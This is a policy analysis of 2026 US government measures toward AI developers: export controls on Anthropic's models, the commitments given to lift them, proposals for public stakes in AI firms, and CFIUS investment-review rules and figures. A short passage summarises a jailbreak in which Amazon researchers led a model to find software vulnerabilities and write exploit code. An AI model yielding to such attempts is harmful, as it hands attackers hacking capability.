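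A company's attitude is not one of the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter, so he needed to cite the risk from foreign military intelligence whether or not it was his main concern. Both reasons may be sincere. But if the official was right about the cause, a more cooperative reply from Anthropic might have prevented a worldwide shutdown.

Officials were also worried about China. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern would explain the order's focus on foreign users better than a jailbreak would. However, it is a reason to restrict Mythos 5, which went to chosen partners, but not Fable 5, which anyone could use.

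Anthropic responded on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, but none had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

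The company gave more detail on 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the Amazon report with the government. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

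If these results are right, removing Fable 5 denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. But the results come from a company defending its product. The House members had asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, which was the right question for checking the results. The department offered no public comparison in June.

A better argument for the government is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from an exceptionally strong hacking tool. A minor bypass might have led someone to a major one. Officials couldn't judge from outside how quickly Anthropic would fix the safeguards, so its reaction to the warning was relevant. This could justify pressing for an urgent repair, and perhaps a short pause, but not applying the order to allied governments' testers.

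Just Security notes that the earlier supply-chain-risk designation led some people to suspect that the administration was singling out Anthropic. The administration's request to OpenAI later in June weakens that suspicion, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

### The exemptions of 26 June

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that talks had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in Annex A of the letter, or to the foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

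Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because Lutnick could approve its users by name. That makes sense as a precaution, but it also meant the Commerce Department was choosing a private company's customers. Axios reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. He also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not say what this involved.

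OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 the same day, 26 June, at the government's request. It had shared its partners' names with officials and, in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, called the restriction a "short-term step". Both companies could then offer their strongest models only to customers the government knew about, Anthropic because of a legal order and OpenAI because it had agreed to a request.

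### The return of Fable 5

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick attached conditions: Anthropic would tell the government about malicious activity, search for security risks and fix them, and contribute to standards for future models. Steptoe describes the condition on future models more strongly, as an agreement to coordinate launches with the government.

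Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
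- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these commitments lets the government veto a release, and Anthropic announced no penalty for breaking them. But they require much more of the company than a repair to Fable 5 would have.

Anthropic made that repair too, by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its technical judgment is unlikely to have been the reason for the order.

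The controls ended after the repair, but the conditions on future models suggest that officials also used the shutdown to get wider cooperation. They also kept influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners would get access.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and said it would also seek an injunction while the case continued. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors. MLex's *Anthropic customer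 Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

The department lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on their legality appears to have followed. Courts often dismiss a case once the government withdraws the disputed order, unless the plaintiff can show that a similar order is likely. Legion could cite Lutnick's statement that he might adjust the requirements. Without a ruling, the department can still apply the same interpretation of the law to another model.

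HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience that negotiation may work faster than a lawsuit. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because Anthropic had won its preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's measures only 17 days after suing. But Anthropic had other reasons to avoid a second legal dispute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company had just filed to go public, and that investors would worry if the government could switch off its models at will.

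### Whether voluntary agreements stay voluntary

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised voluntary testing, ten days before Lutnick's letter. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the testing scheme, even though it is voluntary on paper.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiences in June support this argument. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If those requests came before 12 June, the government issued its order after Anthropic refused them. OpenAI then received its own request and agreed. The 30 June commitments look even less voluntary, because Anthropic made them while it needed the government's permission to sell its main product abroad. In that respect they resemble a CFIUS mitigation agreement.

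There are also good reasons to think the testing agreements remained voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in early May, before the department had ever used export controls in this way, so fear of such an order can't explain why they signed. Lutnick was responding to a report about a product already on sale. He wasn't punishing Anthropic for refusing to be tested, since it had worked with government testers before the launch.

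Carrying out the threat also has drawbacks for the government. The order cut off allies, drew objections from both parties in Congress and rested on a legal theory that a court might reject, so officials could hardly repeat it every time a developer declined a meeting. Anthropic also had its own reasons to cooperate. On the day of the order, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law.

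A developer can probably still decline a general testing agreement without receiving a letter like Lutnick's. A request to delay or limit a particular model is much harder to refuse, because developers now know what the department is prepared to do. They may also have noticed that Anthropic's cooperation before the launch did not protect it, while OpenAI avoided an order by letting officials see its customer list.

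## Government shares in companies

A shareholding can give a government a lasting claim on a company's profits, a lasting say in its decisions, or both, whereas an export order or a request to delay a launch settles a single matter. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies by June 2026. They included mining firms, chipmakers and quantum computing companies, but no frontier AI developer.

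The government's deals with U.S. Steel and Intel are useful precedents because their terms are largely public and very different. The government got extensive veto powers over U.S. Steel but no money. It got shares in Intel worth billions of dollars, with almost no formal power over the company.

### U.S. Steel: vetoes without money

President Biden banned Nippon Steel's $14.2 billion purchase of U.S. Steel after CFIUS's members failed to agree on conditions that would remove the security risk. President Trump amended the ban in June 2025. Under the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, the purchase is prohibited unless the companies sign a national security agreement, and the prohibition applies again if they break it.

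The agreement is confidential, but the companies disclosed its main terms. Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028 and to put American citizens in key management posts. U.S. Steel issued a single golden share to the government. The law firm Cravath cites media reports that the government can't sell this share and gets no economic benefit from it. The share lets the government appoint one director. Spotlight PA (2025) reports that the risk of a permanent block forced Nippon to offer the golden share and raise its investment.

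Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant part of U.S. Steel's 2025 charter. The company needs the government's written consent to:

- amend the charter;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad;
- reduce, waive or delay the promised investments;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City works before June 2027, or any other production site before June 2035, with exceptions for temporary idling and events outside its control;
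- depart from officials' recommendations on trade complaints;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market benchmark;
- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, apart from commercial loans and support for research in Japan;
- cut employees' base salaries before June 2030;
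- make material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless they benefit the company or its customers.

A few of these vetoes, such as the one on Japanese government money, address the risks of foreign ownership. Others have little to do with who owns the company. The price floor, for instance, stops U.S. Steel from heavily undercutting its American competitors, which seems more like industrial policy than protection against a hostile buyer.

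The government soon used its veto to stop U.S. Steel from closing its Granite City works in Illinois. The company had announced the closure, which would have cut 800 jobs, in September 2025. It complied with the veto, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review.

The charter gives these vetoes to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments at other times. Techdirt describes this as one politician's personal capture of a company. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global (2025) that direct presidential involvement was unique but might change little in practice, because the agencies report to the President anyway. In November 2025, Trump passed the vetoes to a Commerce Department official and appointed one of the department's lawyers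 to the board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

Lawyers disagree about how new this is. David Plotinsky, who formerly led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that CFIUS often imposes similar conditions through ordinary mitigation agreements, though he knew of no earlier case that required capital spending. In *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) say they believe this was the first time CFIUS had required a permanent golden share. They warn that the precedent allows CFIUS to effectively nationalize any American business with a conceivable link to national or economic security.

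That goes too far, because CFIUS can act only when it has a foreign deal to review, and the companies can refuse its conditions by abandoning the deal. But the central point is right, because a review of a Japanese buyer gave the government lasting power over an American company. The charter can't change without the government's consent, so a later American owner would presumably face the same vetoes.

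The Harvard Law Review article describes golden shares as a welcome, more flexible alternative to fixed conditions, because a company can try to persuade officials not to use a veto. It also argues that a legal challenge would probably fail, because courts cannot review the President's finding of a security threat and the executive largely defines the concern that the conditions have to resolve.

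If a frontier AI developer sold a large stake to a foreign investor, officials could ask for a golden share with a veto over decisions such as moving model weights abroad. Cooley and colleagues note that nothing currently prevents CFIUS from requiring a golden share without the President's involvement. Officials would have less leverage over a small investment, because the developer could turn down the investment and raise the money at home.

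### Intel: shares without much power

In August 2025 the federal government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel, in a deal that involved no foreign buyer. According to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, the government in effect converted subsidies Intel was due to receive under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 into shares. The price was $20.47 a share, below the market price, or about $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares.

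Intel (2025) describes the government's ownership as passive. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, "with limited exceptions". This arguably strengthens Intel's directors, who can usually count on the government's votes if other shareholders oppose them.

The government also received a five-year warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares, about another 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant therefore discourages a sale that officials would dislike, but it does not let them block one.

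The government can also sell its Intel shares. In September 2025 Intel registered them for possible resale, as its agreement with the Commerce Department required. The department that owns the shares also administers export controls on chips, so CSIS still sees a risk of informal influence, which Intel's written terms can't rule out.

These two deals suggest that the administration's aims varied. It wanted control over particular decisions at U.S. Steel but accepted a financial stake in Intel with few powers.

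### Three proposals for AI developers

In April 2026, before most politicians had raised the idea of public ownership, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also privately suggested a government shareholding to administration officials, Lichtenberg reports. In early July, the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted each of the leading AI companies to give 5% of its equity to the fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its own equity, and that the talks with the White House had gone on for over a year.

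OpenAI may sincerely want to share its gains, but it would also have practical reasons to make this offer. A small donation could reduce support for forcing the company to give up much more. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, said in June that he had been warning other executives for six months that the government would nationalize them. OpenAI would also not be at a disadvantage to its rivals if all the leading developers gave the same percentage.

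President Trump's proposal is much less definite. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in the leading developers. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President Vance later said Trump supported giving the public a stake and preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. The R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

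Senator Bernie Sanders has the only proposal with a full legal text. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the government held half of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue another 100 to the government and so halve everyone else's percentage. Whenever the company later issued new shares, it would owe the government an equal number.

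The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as frontier developers. Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Reason (2026) objects that this amounts to a new regulatory regime on top of a seizure of property.

A seven-person commission, appointed by the President from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, would manage the shares. It would cast all their votes and appoint as many directors as the shares allowed. Those directors would pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a shareholder majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

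| | OpenAI's proposal | Trump's remarks | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1–5% of OpenAI; reportedly 5% of each leading developer | Not specified | 50% of every class of shares |
| Price to the government | Nothing | Not specified | Nothing; companies pay a tax in new shares |
| Votes | Not reported | Not specified | Full votes |
| Board seats | Not reported | Not specified | As many as the shares allow |
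| Who receives the returns | Citizens, through a public wealth fund | The public, by a method not specified | The public, through payments and social spending |
| Standing in December 2026 | Talks reported in July; apparently no agreement | Apparently no formal plan | Introduced on 18 June; not law |

Roll Call (2026) judged that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although Sanders could reintroduce it.

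None of these proposals has taken effect, so they are evidence of what their backers want, or want others to think they want. They show that public ownership has support in both parties and inside the industry, but not how officials would use their shares. They are also weak evidence about the government as a whole, because Sanders speaks for himself and OpenAI is a company. The most informative fact may be that OpenAI's talks had lasted more than a year by July without a deal. A government determined to own part of a developer would probably have moved faster when offered free shares, unless it was holding out for better terms.

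### What a stake would bring in money and power

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a billion shares at $1,000 each. To give the government 5%, the company issues about 52.6 million new non-voting shares. The government's stake is worth $50 billion, and the value of each existing share falls to about $950. An investor who owned 10% of the company now owns 9.5%.

In a good year the company earns $20 billion before tax and pays $10 billion in dividends. The government receives $500 million of that for its 5% stake, roughly $1.50 for each person in the United States. The federal corporate tax, at 21% of profits, could raise up to $4.2 billion from the same company. Most of the stake's value therefore lies in growth. If the company doubles in value, the government gains another $50 billion on paper, even if the company has no taxable profit that year.

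The same government could instead take a golden share modelled on the one in U.S. Steel. It would receive no dividend and have nothing to sell, however much the company grew. But where a non-voting shareholder could only object or sell, the government could stop the developer from moving its headquarters abroad or publishing the weights of its best model, if the charter listed those decisions.

A veto would let officials stop a release, but they would need a contract or a power such as the Defense Production Act to require the company to train a military model or serve the Pentagon first. The government could also hold both a financial stake and a share with a veto, so a small financial stake would not show that officials had given up on control.

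### The case for sharing the gains

Sanders's bill supports his argument about humanity's collective work by comparing AI to Alaska's oil, which funds a yearly dividend to residents ($1,000 in 2025). The comparison is imperfect because Alaska owns much of the land its oil comes from, whereas companies paid for the computers and research behind their models. A better argument is that if AI replaces a lot of paid work, income will move from wages to shareholders, and people who own no shares will lose out.

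*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is enough to pay that amount. But the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends, and fast-growing AI companies often pay little or nothing. The commission could use its votes to press for higher dividends, but that would leave the companies less money for research and computing power.

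Sanders also wants control, and said the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". Someone who only wants to share the wealth could support non-voting shares or a broad-based tax, which the R Street Institute prefers.

### Political pressure, conflicts of interest and bailouts

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already under way. He warned that America could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Trump endorsed the idea of public stakes hours later, so the administration's supporters were divided.

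R Street warns of political pressure on AI models' answers, citing Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. This is good evidence that officials will put pressure on speech. But Carr threatened the broadcasters without a shareholding in them, which shows that keeping the government out of ownership wouldn't prevent such pressure, although voting shares would make it easier to apply and harder to resist.

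American Action Forum is also concerned that Sanders's bill could harm competition. One commission would appoint directors at rival AI companies, although American antitrust law generally bars the same person from serving on the boards of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals' conduct, but directors with the same instructions might vote alike anyway.

A government that regulates a company it partly owns also has a conflict of interest, as CSIS and Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, point out. In the example above, a safety finding that delayed a model and cut the developer's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper, 500 times the annual budget of the federal testing centre. The officials who manage the stake would therefore have a reason to want a different finding. Officials might also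 be tempted to regulate newcomers more strictly than the companies whose shares the government holds.

The government can have this conflict without owning shares. CSIS notes that the government lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for part of the revenue, so it already profits from exports that it restricts for security reasons. A fund with non-voting shares and independent managers would reduce the problem for AI developers, though the President and Congress would still know how much public money was at stake.

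Lichtenberg raises the possibility that buying shares could be a disguised bailout. If the government bought new shares in companies that were losing money, taxpayers would be covering losses that private investors had chosen to risk. OpenAI's internal documents reportedly projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic, by contrast, expected its first profitable quarter in 2026.

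The bailout objection is much weaker against OpenAI's offer and Sanders's bill, because neither would pay the companies anything for their shares. The danger would come later, if a developer got into financial trouble after millions of people had come to expect a yearly payment that depended on that company. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but a later Congress could still pay for a rescue from the general budget.

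## US review of foreign investment: rules and statistics

The federal government got its vetoes over U.S. Steel only because a foreign company wanted to buy it. A foreign investor in a frontier AI developer could give officials a similar opportunity. That would depend largely on the investor's rights as a shareholder and possibly on whether the Commerce Department was restricting exports of the developer's models when the parties signed the deal. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, works mainly under rules the Treasury issued in 2020 (31 CFR part 800).

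### Which investments CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. The regulations define control as the power to decide important matters for a company, rather than as a percentage of its shares. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls*, the committee has long interpreted control as closer to "substantial influence". Under the rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, buying part of a company counts if that part is a business in its own right, so a developer couldn't avoid review by selling only its research division.

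Since 2018 CFIUS has also had power over some investments that do not give the investor control. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) describes these as deals that give the investor certain nonpublic technical information, involvement in the company's substantive decisions, or rights such as a board seat, a board observer's seat, or the power to nominate someone to either.

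This wider power applies only to companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The regulations call these companies "TID U.S. businesses". An AI developer may qualify most easily through the data category. FindLaw's copy of the rules gives the example of a credit reporting agency with reports on more than a million people. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom ask about their health or debts, probably holds sensitive data too, though that depends on what it stores and whether it can link the records to individuals.

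### How a review works

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file anyway because CFIUS can review an unreported deal at any time but can't normally reopen one it has cleared.

The parties can file either a declaration or a notice. A declaration is a short filing that CFIUS must answer within 30 days by clearing the deal, asking for a full notice, starting a review itself, or telling the parties that it can't reach a conclusion from the declaration. A notice is longer and begins a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation. CFIUS can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and if it refers the deal to the President, he has another 15 days to decide. A single notice can therefore take up to 120 days. The process often takes longer because parties who haven't settled their differences with CFIUS can withdraw the notice and file again, which starts a new review period.

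If officials find a risk, they can negotiate or impose mitigation. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* covering 2025 lists the kinds of measures they used. Some restricted the transfer of intellectual property or limited who could see a technology. Others kept facilities in the United States, restricted communication between the company and its foreign investor, or placed a government-approved director or security officer in the company.

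The list also includes assurances that the company will keep supplying the US government. The Pentagon wanted reliable supply from Anthropic but had no investment review in which to demand it. If a foreign investor sought a large stake in a developer, officials could have the chance to demand such assurances, although CFIUS may impose conditions only to address risks that the deal itself creates.

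In July 2026 CFIUS published a guide to the eight kinds of risk it most often finds. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50*, these are critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. Several could apply to a frontier developer. The list does not include the release of a dangerous model, the risk that testing agreements are meant to address.

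The President can prohibit a deal if there is credible evidence that the foreign investor might threaten national security and no other law deals with the threat adequately. Presidents have issued orders prohibiting 11 deals since 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service, though two of the orders never took effect. Four of the 11 deals involved semiconductor companies, and none involved a frontier AI developer.

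The US government can order a foreign buyer to undo an unreported deal years later. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought the American display-equipment maker Jupiter Systems in 2020, and President Trump ordered it to sell in 2025. Kirkland & Ellis reports that Suirui didn't comply, so the Justice Department sued. A federal court has since rejected the parent company's due process arguments and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward.

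### A state fund buys into an AI developer

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a foreign government wants to invest in an American AI developer that is worth $1 trillion and holds enough sensitive data to count as a TID business. The fund isn't from Australia, Canada, New Zealand or Britain, whose investors can be exempt from some of the rules.

**A passive stake.** If the fund buys 5% of the company in non-voting shares, with no board rights, no technical information and no part in decisions, CFIUS can't review the investment, even though it is worth $50 billion. An indirect stake on similar terms is also outside review. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, describes an investor who sits on the advisory board of an investment fund but can't control the fund and gets none of the listed rights in the company the fund has bought into.

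**An observer seat or technical information.** The fund buys the same 5%, but may also send an observer to board meetings. CFIUS can now review the deal, as it could if the fund instead got unpublished details of how the developer trains its models. There is no minimum stake, and an example in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* treats a 4% stake with an observer seat as reviewable. The fund still has no duty to file, but if it doesn't, CFIUS may open a review after the fund has paid for the shares.

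If the fund buys shares that carry 25% of the votes, it must file at least 30 days before the deal closes. eCFR's *Substantial interest* sets two thresholds for this duty: the investor must acquire at least 25% of the votes in a TID business, and a single foreign state must hold at least 49% of the votes in the investor. The duty applies only to deals that CFIUS can review. A 25% holder usually has substantial influence, but if a founder kept most of the votes and the fund got no board or information rights, the fund's lawyers could argue that CFIUS had no power to review the deal.

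Whether a government meets the 49% threshold can depend on small differences higher in the chain of ownership. In one official example, a government owns 75% of a parent company, which owns 51% of the investor. Because the parent has a majority, the rules treat it as owning all of the investor, so the government's share counts as 75%. If the parent owned 49%, the government's share would be 49% of 75%, or 36.75%, and this duty to file would not apply. For an investment fund run by a general partner, only the government's share of the general partner counts. A government could therefore supply nearly all the money for a privately managed fund without meeting the threshold, although CFIUS could still review the fund's investment if it came with the listed rights.

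The table shows how the answers change with the developer's status. The last column applies if the developer's models are critical technology and the developer needs a licence to export them to the fund's country.

| The fund's stake | Developer is not a TID business | Developer holds sensitive data | Models also count as critical technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, no rights | Outside review | Outside review | Outside review |
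| 5%, with an observer seat or technical information | Outside review | Reviewable; filing voluntary | Filing mandatory |
| 25% of the votes | Reviewable if it could give control; filing voluntary | Filing mandatory | Filing mandatory |

So export controls on models would most affect small investments that come with access. They would also affect private investors, because the duty in the last column applies whether or not a state owns the fund.

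### How an export control could create a duty to file

Before October 2020, the duty to report critical-technology deals depended on whether the company worked in one of 27 listed industries. The Treasury Department replaced that test with one based on export licences. Reporting is now mandatory if the company makes a critical technology, the investor gets control or one of the listed rights, and the company would need US permission to export the technology to that investor.

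The test is based on a hypothetical export, so according to Cleary Gottlieb it doesn't matter whether the company has ever sold the technology abroad or plans to. The test also applies to anyone who holds 25% or more of the foreign investor, so a fund from a country to which exports need no licence may have to file because of a large shareholder from a country to which they do.

The June 2026 letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have triggered this duty for Anthropic's investors. The argument has four steps:

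1. CFIUS's definition of critical technology includes "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code.
2. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) as one of his two legal grounds for requiring a licence.
3. If the letter was a control under that section, Anthropic was producing critical technology while it was in force.
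4. The letter required a licence for every foreign national in the world, so Anthropic would have needed one to export the models to any foreign investor.

On this reading, a Japanese pension fund that signed a deal in mid-June for a 1% stake and an observer's seat had to notify CFIUS before closing. That would be unusual, because export controls normally distinguish between countries, and many investors from allied countries need no licence. The fund might also have needed a Commerce Department licence before Anthropic could give it access to the models.

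Some investors would have been exempt from review or filing. Passive stakes are not reviewed, whatever the technology. Certain investors from the four exempt countries don't have to file, and neither does an investment fund under exclusively American management, as long as its foreign partners get no special access. Existing foreign shareholders would have been affected only if they gained new rights.

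Under the regulations, whether something counts as a critical technology depends on its status on the day the parties sign a binding agreement, or at an earlier formal step such as a public offer. In an official example, the government adds a company's product to a control list after the parties sign but before the deal closes. The parties don't have to file, although CFIUS may still be able to review the investment. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted from 12 to 30 June, so only agreements from those 18 days could have created the duty to file.

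Lutnick's partial exemption of 26 June probably changed little for investors. As quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the exemption covered only listed organisations and certain foreign employees, so it did not help unlisted foreign investors.

If this reading is right, the Commerce Department can change who must report to CFIUS by sending a letter to a single company. Developers raise money often and from many investors at once, so a letter that arrived shortly before signing could delay a funding round by at least a month.

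### Whether the June letter counted

No agency appears to have said publicly whether this interpretation of the law is correct. Mayer Brown's analysis of the letter doesn't cover investors.

The best argument for it is the wording of the regulations. The definition depends on whether a technology is "controlled under" the section, and the section provides for interim controls. The Treasury also defined critical technology by reference to export controls, presumably so that the definition would change when the controls did.

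There are good arguments on the other side. Moore & Van Allen's *New Treasury Department Regulations Expand CFIUS Authority*, written when the rules were new, predicted that future rulemaking would fill this category. That suggests published rules for a whole technology rather than a private letter about two products. CFIUS's own report also says these technologies are identified through an "interagency process" under section 1758(a). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global.

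Kessler's answer could support either side. He may have meant that an interim control doesn't require the usual identification process, in which case the models could still count as critical technology. Or he may have been relying on Lutnick's other legal ground, the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. The power to act on that risk covers any item subject to the export regulations, but CFIUS's definition of critical technology doesn't mention it. If the letter was valid only on that ground, it created no duty for investors.

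Some developers might also count as making critical technology because of their model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule put controls on the weights of certain models, and it can still be law even if officials don't enforce it. If weights are still on the Commerce Department's control list for a reason that CFIUS's definition recognises, such as regional stability, some developers may have been making critical technology since 2025 without anyone treating them that way.

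I don't think the June letter's wording settles the matter, and the missing identification process seems the most serious problem for the reading.

A cautious investor would probably file anyway, since a declaration has no fee and usually takes a month, while failing to file a mandatory one can lead to a penalty. In 2025, CFIUS issued two formal findings that parties had broken the mandatory filing rules.

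Export controls could also make CFIUS less likely to act on a deal once it has been filed. The committee clears a deal when other laws adequately address the risk. If an investor already needs a licence to see a model's technical details, officials have less reason to write the same restriction into a mitigation agreement. Similarly, the law firm Covington says the Justice Department's new data security rules could make some CFIUS conditions on personal data unnecessary.

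### The 2025 figures

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, of which 140 were declarations and 207 were notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and reached no conclusion on 11. The parties withdrew the remaining one. The parties said 51 of the 140 declarations were mandatory.

CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no acceptable conditions or the parties refused the ones it proposed. The President prohibited two other deals.

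Because of the refilings, there were fewer deals than notices. Kirkland & Ellis estimates that there were about 170 deals, of which security objections ended nine, or roughly one in twenty. This share understates CFIUS's influence because it leaves out investors who never made an offer or who gave up a board seat in advance to avoid review.

Refiling also distorts the figures for individual countries. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than those of any other country, but Kirkland & Ellis calculates that these represent at most about 15 deals. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals. The Emirates are the most relevant of the three to AI because their state-backed funds invest in it. Emirati investors filed 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, 42 of them for companies in finance, information and services.

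CFIUS found thousands of possible unreported deals in 2025, using tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. It examined 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. In two other cases, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request. The number of requests has changed little in recent years, with 11 in 2022, 13 in 2023 and 12 in 2024. The law firm Covington has seen many inquiries into unreported deals by investors from allied countries.

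### How often CFIUS imposes conditions

Covington put the share of notices with mitigation at about 8%, and Kirkland & Ellis put it at 12%. Both figures can be derived from CFIUS's report, but they measure different things.

| What is counted | Notices | Share of 207 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals cleared under a mitigation agreement | 15 | 7% |
| All mitigation agreements, including two for abandoned deals | 17 | 8% |
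| Any mitigation measure or condition | 25 | 12% |

The 12% is CFIUS's own figure and uses a broad definition of mitigation. It includes five deals that the parties abandoned while accepting conditions, and two on which CFIUS imposed temporary measures during its review. Those bring the total to 24. The 25th is probably a deal for which, according to a footnote, CFIUS negotiated temporary measures.

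The most useful estimate of how often the government allows foreign investment on conditions is 7% of cases, or 9% by Kirkland & Ellis's calculation, which counts each deal once. Most foreign investors who file are therefore cleared without a formal agreement, but those who sign one can be bound for years. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025. Its staff made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024, a drop Covington attributes mainly to staff losses, other duties and limits on spending and travel.

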